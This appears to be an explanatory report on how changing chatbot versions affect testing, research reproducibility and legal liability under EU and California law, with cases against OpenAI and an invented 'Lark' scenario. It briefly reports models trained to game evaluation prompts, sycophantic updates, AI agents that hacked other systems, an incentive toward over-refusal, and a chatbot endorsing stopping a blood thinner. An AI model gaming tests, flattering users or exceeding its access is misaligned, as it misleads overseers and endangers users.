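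Developers could also game the thresholds. If they know the prompts, they can train a model to keep its answers to them stable while its other behavior changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but admit this wouldn't eliminate the problem. A developer could also split a large update into several small ones that each stay below the limit. To prevent this, a regulator could require developers to compare each update with the last fully evaluated version instead of the previous version.

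Disclosure also carries a security risk. Attackers might learn from a detailed notice about a new classifier which technique had worked and which variations to try next. If the developer had to publish the notice before the classifier was running everywhere, attackers could use the technique in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to announce the date, affected products and general purpose, and give sensitive details only to a regulator or an approved auditor. Anthropic did something similar when it announced Fable 5's new classifier in June 2026.

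If a developer announces only "safety improvements," customers can't tell whether to retest their products. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but it is seldom a reason to hide that a safeguard exists, as Anthropic did at first with Fable 5's limits on AI research.

### What pinning fixes for businesses

A business that pins a snapshot can decide when to move to new weights. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends treating a new model like any other software a product depends on. The business writes tests for its own tasks, runs them on the new version and switches only if the results meet its standards.

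Pinning a model version keeps only the weights the same. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and took weeks to detect. A business should therefore repeat its tests regularly, even if it hasn't changed anything. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that many outside tests check whether a provider has swapped one model for another, but a customer also needs to know whether a pinned version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 still behaves as it did last month.

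Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in that snapshot between June and December 2025, or in any of the other 18 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. Their one-letter test could have missed a new classifier, but it would probably have detected new weights.

A pinned snapshot also keeps its faults. If a developer fixes a weakness by retraining the model, customers using the snapshot don't get the fix until they switch. The developer eventually retires the snapshot, so pinning gives a business time to prepare for an update but can't prevent it.

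### Repeating a study

Researchers need the exact model for longer than most businesses do, because others may want to check a result years later. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that tested eight model variants. The provider withdrew four of them a month later, so nobody can now repeat the study as designed. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports that in medicine, peer review alone can take up much of the time a model remains available. Commercial models made up 77.7% of the language models cited in the papers it examined.

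Sometimes another company keeps hosting a model after its developer retires it. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic removed it from its own API. But a host may use different filters or settings, so the results may not match those from the developer's API.

Many studies would be hard to repeat even if every model stayed online unchanged, because their records are incomplete. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025) found only five of 69 studies fit for a repeat. The researchers partly reproduced two of these and could not reproduce the other three. In a wider set of 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data, and eight didn't name a specific model.

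Researchers who need lasting access can run an open-weight model on their own computers and save the weights, the software version and the settings. Those who study a commercial chatbot can record the snapshot name, the dates and the full prompts, and publish every answer. Others can then check the analysis after the developer withdraws the model, though they can't ask it new questions.

Chen and colleagues had published the prompts and GPT-4's answers from their 2023 study, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see that the model was listing possible factors without checking them. Because OpenAI still offered both snapshots, Narayanan and Kapoor could also test the composite numbers that the first version of the study had left out.

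## Legal responsibility for a product that keeps changing

If somebody claims that a chatbot injured them, a court has to decide whether the version they used was defective and who should pay. Product liability law developed around goods that the maker cannot change after selling them. Legislators and judges are now adapting it to products that may change every week.

### Why control brings responsibility

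A company that sells a toaster loses control of it at the sale, so it makes sense to ask whether the toaster was safe at that time. The developer of a hosted chatbot keeps control after release and can add or remove a fault years after a customer signed up, so the original release date is a poor cutoff for the developer's responsibility.

The argument is strongest for faults that an update adds. Users of GPT-4o in April 2025 couldn't inspect the new version, refuse it or keep the old one. Only OpenAI could have prevented the fault, and it chose when to release the update.

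Control over a chatbot isn't enough to make a developer responsible for a fault it leaves in place, because nobody can repair a fault they don't know about. Once the developer knows of a danger and has a reasonable way to reduce it, leaving it alone is also a choice. But if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could avoid responsibility by not looking for faults, so the rule also has to cover those that a careful developer would have found.

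A developer can often roll back an update, edit a prompt or restrict a feature while it works on a proper fix. The proper fix may be slow, since retraining can take weeks and a rushed repair may cause new harm. It is therefore fair to judge a developer on how quickly it took the best step available, but not to expect it to fix every jailbreak immediately.

Users also contribute to some harms. Someone who spends hours defeating a safeguard to hurt themselves has a weaker claim than someone who asked an ordinary medical question, which is a reason to divide responsibility according to the facts. But the user's behavior doesn't excuse the developer when it was predictable, as when a person in distress keeps returning to a chatbot that agrees with them, and it doesn't weaken the claim of a bystander whom the user injures.

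Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The hardest objection is that if each update brings new legal risk, a developer might prefer to leave a mediocre version alone. Making developers liable for failing to release safety updates as well removes much of that incentive. A developer that fears lawsuits still has a reason to make its chatbot refuse too many requests, because people who are wrongly refused help can seldom sue.

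European politicians are divided over how far this liability should go. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that in October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the Act mostly sets duties and fines, and fines don't compensate injured people.

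### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, introduces strict liability for software in the European Union. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software and AI systems, whether people install them or use them over the internet. It also covers free services that a business provides.

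A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and whether the product can learn after release. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that its product behaved unexpectedly if it designed the product in a way that allowed this.

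The most important provisions for chatbots concern control. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defense if the defect comes from something within its control:

- software, including an update;
- a missing update that was necessary to maintain safety;
- a related digital service;
- a substantial modification.

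A developer has control of a product if it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted chatbot has control for as long as it runs the service.

The scope of the provision on missing updates is unclear because the article refers broadly to safety, while the explanatory text before it concentrates on cybersecurity. The provision clearly covers a flaw that lets a stranger steal a user's files. Its wording also fits a chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions, but a developer could argue that legislators had security patches in mind. The directive creates no general duty to issue updates, but it makes the manufacturer liable if the lack of one leaves the product defective and somebody suffers a covered injury.

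The range of covered injuries is fairly narrow. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use only for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination don't qualify by themselves. Applied to the kinds of change that chatbots go through, the rules would probably work like this:

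| Event | Probable result |
|---|---|
| An update makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice, and a user is hurt | The developer can't defend itself by saying the fault arose after launch |
| A developer releases a safer version | This alone doesn't prove that the old version was defective |
| An update makes a programming tool worse and costs a company money | The company has no claim under the directive |
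| A companion chatbot turns cold and its user grieves | The user has a claim only for medically recognized harm, and must still show a defect |
| A business substantially changes another firm's model outside that firm's control and sells the result | The business becomes liable as a manufacturer |

Developers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. Because they keep control of a hosted chatbot after release, this defense weakens as research advances. It would have been a weak defense for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, since Anthropic had published a test for sycophancy years earlier. A court can also reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not just because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. Terms of service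 can't exclude liability to an injured person.

A less obvious defense may matter more. The directive excludes information as such, so a developer could argue that it does not cover bad advice from a chatbot. In 2021, in a case against the Austrian publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because it generates the advice by running software, which the directive expressly treats as a product. Even so, whether the advice counts as information could be the main point in dispute in a lawsuit over it.

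The old law still governs chatbots and other products placed on the market before December 9, 2026. If a later update substantially modifies a product, the European Union treats it as a new product from the day of the update. Unless other product safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A new model with new abilities might qualify, but a small adjustment to tone probably wouldn't. For some time, courts may have to decide which law applies before they consider the injury.

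### National implementation

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. (The same alert explains that a correction moved the start by a day, since the original text covered only products placed on the market "after 9 December.")

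Germany has since put its law in place too. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed it on October 8 and the official gazette published it on October 27. Austria's justice ministry took comments on a draft until November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

The delay matters because an injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive. In a country that hasn't passed a new law, judges have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. If that isn't enough, the injured person may have a claim against the state for implementing the directive late.

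National laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive is meant to prevent stricter or looser rules. Finland will continue to exclude the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, as the directive permits, while Germany keeps the defense for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that could make it easier for claimants to get help with proof, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the rules of proof, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

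### How the EU AI Act treats changes

The AI Act is meant mainly to prevent harm, by requiring developers to assess and document their systems. It has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider can describe the changes in advance, and they then don't count as substantial modifications.

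An ordinary chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, so this rule wouldn't cover most updates to ChatGPT or Claude. The duties for high-risk systems will also start later than planned. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since July 27, 2026, changed the Act's timetable and some of its duties.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything the original developer does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update therefore doesn't create a new model with new duties, but the developer must keep the model's documentation current.

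The guidelines treat another company that modifies the model differently. As a rule of thumb, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

computing power for the modification > ⅓ × computing power for the original

If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. Few businesses come close to that. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a customer fine-tunes it on 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each. If each token takes about the same computing power, the customer uses roughly one 19-millionth of what the developer used.

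The threshold is easy to apply and spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, training a Llama model on 1,600 harmless examples was enough to make it explain how to rob a bank. The Product Liability Directive has no such threshold, so a customer who isn't a model provider under the AI Act could still be liable as a manufacturer.

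### Updated safety reports

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models, which it describes as posing systemic risk, to assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons. Most leading developers have signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this, though Meta declined. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model and have to update it when they have reason to think their earlier safety case no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer could be reasons. If a developer's own change is the cause, the developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing that change.

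This rule is one of the few that can delay an update, but the developer is the first to judge whether its safety case still holds. The code also focuses on large-scale dangers, so it would be more likely to catch an update that made a model better at hacking than one that caused it to flatter people.

Abraham and Bucknall criticize current rules for focusing on the model's weights, when many changes are made to prompts, classifiers and routers. The code partly addresses this criticism, since a change in safeguards can also undermine a safety case. But developers still have a lot of discretion over which changes count, and the disclosure triggers the two researchers propose are meant to close that gap.

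### Incident reports and enforcement

The Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code sets deadlines for the first report, which run from when the developer learns that its model was probably involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
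| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Security flaws can trigger a second set of reports. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A flaw like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot would probably count as a vulnerability, but it is less clear that a jailbreak would.

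Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stanciuc reported in October that the Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other systems. Investigations of hacking may not reveal much about how the Commission will treat a routine chatbot update.

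Another proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, would cover general chatbots directly. It would require child-safety testing and safeguards against designs likely to make children emotionally dependent, but Morrison Foerster doesn't expect the EU to adopt it before 2028.

### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

American regulators have more experience with changes declared in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their possible risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

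The plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners. The retrained version can go to hospitals if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set, doesn't raise more false alarms, and passes the other tests. The maker needs a new authorization if it wants the software to look for tumors too.

This gives the maker a reason to test before it releases an update, and it lets useful updates through quickly. It works well when a product has one purpose and a measurable standard of success, but a general chatbot has neither. Its developer also has to respond to jailbreaks it couldn't have described a year earlier, so a workable plan would need an emergency procedure.

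Usama and Qadir point out that both the FDA's plans and the AI Act's exemption assume that a company can show an update changed only what it declared. They knew of no earlier method that produced such evidence for language models. Their own method worked for some multiple-choice tasks but not for open-ended chat. A regulator could still approve a procedure for testing chatbot updates, but it couldn't yet ask for proof that an update had no effects beyond those declared.

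### California's rules for frontier models and companions

The United States has no general federal law on chatbot updates, which leaves much of the regulation to the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report on a model's uses and restrictions by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

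The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial. Instead, large developers have to explain in a published safety framework how they decide. This is more flexible than a fixed threshold, and outsiders can at least hold a company to its own criteria. But a company with loose criteria could change a model considerably without publishing a new report.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines these incidents mainly as events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that injures someone, so an update that made a chatbot worse at responding to users in despair would probably not qualify.

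California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, addresses that kind of harm more directly. Since January 2026, operators of chatbots that can meet people's social needs have had to maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referrals to crisis services. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. SB 243 doesn't regulate updates separately, but its duties apply continuously, so an operator that accidentally removed crisis referrals in an update could violate the law immediately. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

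A third California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system was defective or that it caused the injury.

### Allegations against OpenAI

Several lawsuits claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe over time. The best-known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, and in October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules for conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to the complaint, in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse discussions of self-harm with one to keep the conversation going. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and instead told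 the model to take care in risky situations.

The family also alleged that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and that the share mentioning self-harm rose from 1.6% to 17%. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had misused it. These are the parties' claims, not findings by a court.

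To win on the claim about weakened rules, the family would have to show that OpenAI weakened the rules, that the new rules changed what ChatGPT did, and that this change contributed to Adam's death. The first is the easiest to check because the guidelines are written down. The rise in Adam's use fits the family's account, but it would also fit a worsening illness.

The sycophantic update that OpenAI released and later withdrew can't have played a part in Adam's death, because he died on April 11, about two weeks before its release. The earlier version from late March, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update, might have contributed.

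Another case concerns harm to people other than the user. Before a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, the suspect had reportedly asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and timing. Florida's attorney general announced an investigation into the chatbot's role, and the widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. The victims can't be blamed for how somebody else used the chatbot, but OpenAI could argue that the gunman's crime, not a fault in ChatGPT, caused the deaths. Neither the investigation nor the lawsuit is a finding that ChatGPT was defective.

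Courts have decided little so far. In May 2025, a federal judge let a mother proceed with her suit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, and wasn't prepared at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. But judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

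### Proving which version somebody used

An injured user often has the conversation but doesn't know which system produced it, because the model name in the app doesn't identify the system. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine developers publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. None of the nine disclosed in API responses how it had routed a request, so even a customer who kept every response might not know which system produced it.

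The date of a conversation may not show which version of the chatbot the user had, either. Suppose a developer has given an update to 40% of users, chosen at random, by the day of a harmful conversation. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not to be true. A 40% chance that the user had the update isn't enough, so the plaintiff needs the developer's records or some sign of the update in the conversation itself.

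Old weights would help experts rerun the conversation, but they would also need the system prompt, the user's memories and the settings from that day. Even then, the model could give a different answer each time. If it gave the harmful answer in 30 of 100 attempts, this would show a serious tendency, but it wouldn't prove that every detail of the reconstruction was right. Developers could make such cases much easier to decide by keeping a dated record of each part of the system and attaching the record's identifier to every answer. They have less reason to do so if missing records make them harder to sue.

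The European Union's directive tries to correct this imbalance. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records and, where proportionate, to present them in an understandable form. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if either is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and courts must protect trade secrets.

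American plaintiffs can also demand documents and question employees under oath before trial, but they generally have to get past a motion to dismiss first. Even then, a court can't order a company to produce records that it lawfully deleted before it expected a lawsuit.

### Later repairs as evidence

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits when a plaintiff can treat a rollback as an admission that the withdrawn version was faulty. If a company makes a change that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use the change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The aim is to avoid punishing companies for making their products safer.

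Rule 407 has limits. A plaintiff can use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury. If a developer fixed a fault for half its users on Monday and somebody in the other half was hurt on Tuesday, the rule wouldn't exclude Monday's fix. Many courts don't treat an internal investigation as a repair, so a frank public explanation of what went wrong could be admissible even when the rollback isn't. This gives companies a reason to keep their explanations vague, even though the rule encourages them to fix faults quickly.

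California's state courts are more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court decided that California's similar rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unrepaired and risk many more lawsuits just to keep a repair from being used as evidence against it. That reasoning also fits the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

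The EU directive has no comparable exclusion. A later update doesn't make the earlier version defective by itself, but courts can consider recalls and other safety measures along with the rest of the evidence.

### One invented case in Germany and California

Suppose a Texas company launches a chatbot called Lark in both places in January 2027:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The company begins releasing an update that makes Lark more supportive |
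| March 4 | Its monitoring finds that the new version sometimes approves of stopping prescribed medicine |
| March 6 | The update has reached 40% of users. Jonas in Munich and Elena in San Diego each ask whether they can stop taking a blood thinner, and Lark agrees |
| March 9 | Both have strokes |
| March 10 | The company restores the old version |

Jonas can sue under Germany's new law. He doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Because the company controlled the update, it can't defend itself by saying Lark was safe in January. Jonas shows the court his conversation and medical records and asks for the company's release logs and test results. If the company withholds them, the court presumes a defect. Since strokes are a typical result of stopping blood thinners, the court may also presume that the defect caused the injury.

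The company could argue that Lark's advice was only information, that Jonas had the old version, or that he ignored his doctor. If the logs prove that he had the old version, his claim about the update fails, though he could still argue that the old version was defective. If his losses are €80,000 and the court assigns him a quarter of the blame, he gets €60,000.

Elena can claim both negligence and strict product liability. For strict liability, she first has to persuade the court that Lark counts as a product. She then needs to show that she had the new version, that it was defective and that its answer led her to stop the medicine. The company's March 4 finding is her best evidence of negligence. It came before her stroke, so the rule on later repairs doesn't exclude it, and the company could have paused the release that day. California would reduce her compensation if she was partly at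 fault.

How Elena could use the March 10 rollback as evidence depends on the court. In a California state court, she could use it to support her strict liability claim. Because the company is from Texas, it could probably move a large claim to federal court, where the judge would normally exclude the rollback as proof of a defect. She could still use it there to respond if the company claimed that it had no practical way to make Lark safer.

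The public rules would add little for either Jonas or Elena. If Lark's model posed systemic risk and the company had signed the EU's code, the company would have 15 days to report Jonas's stroke after learning of Lark's probable role. SB 53 would probably not treat Elena's stroke as a critical safety incident, and SB 243's suicide-prevention procedure doesn't cover blood thinners.

Jonas would have a weaker case if Lark had been on the market since 2025. He would have to argue that the March update was a substantial modification, and the company could dispute this by calling the update a change of tone. If he lost that argument, the old law would apply, and he might first have to prove that a chatbot is a product.
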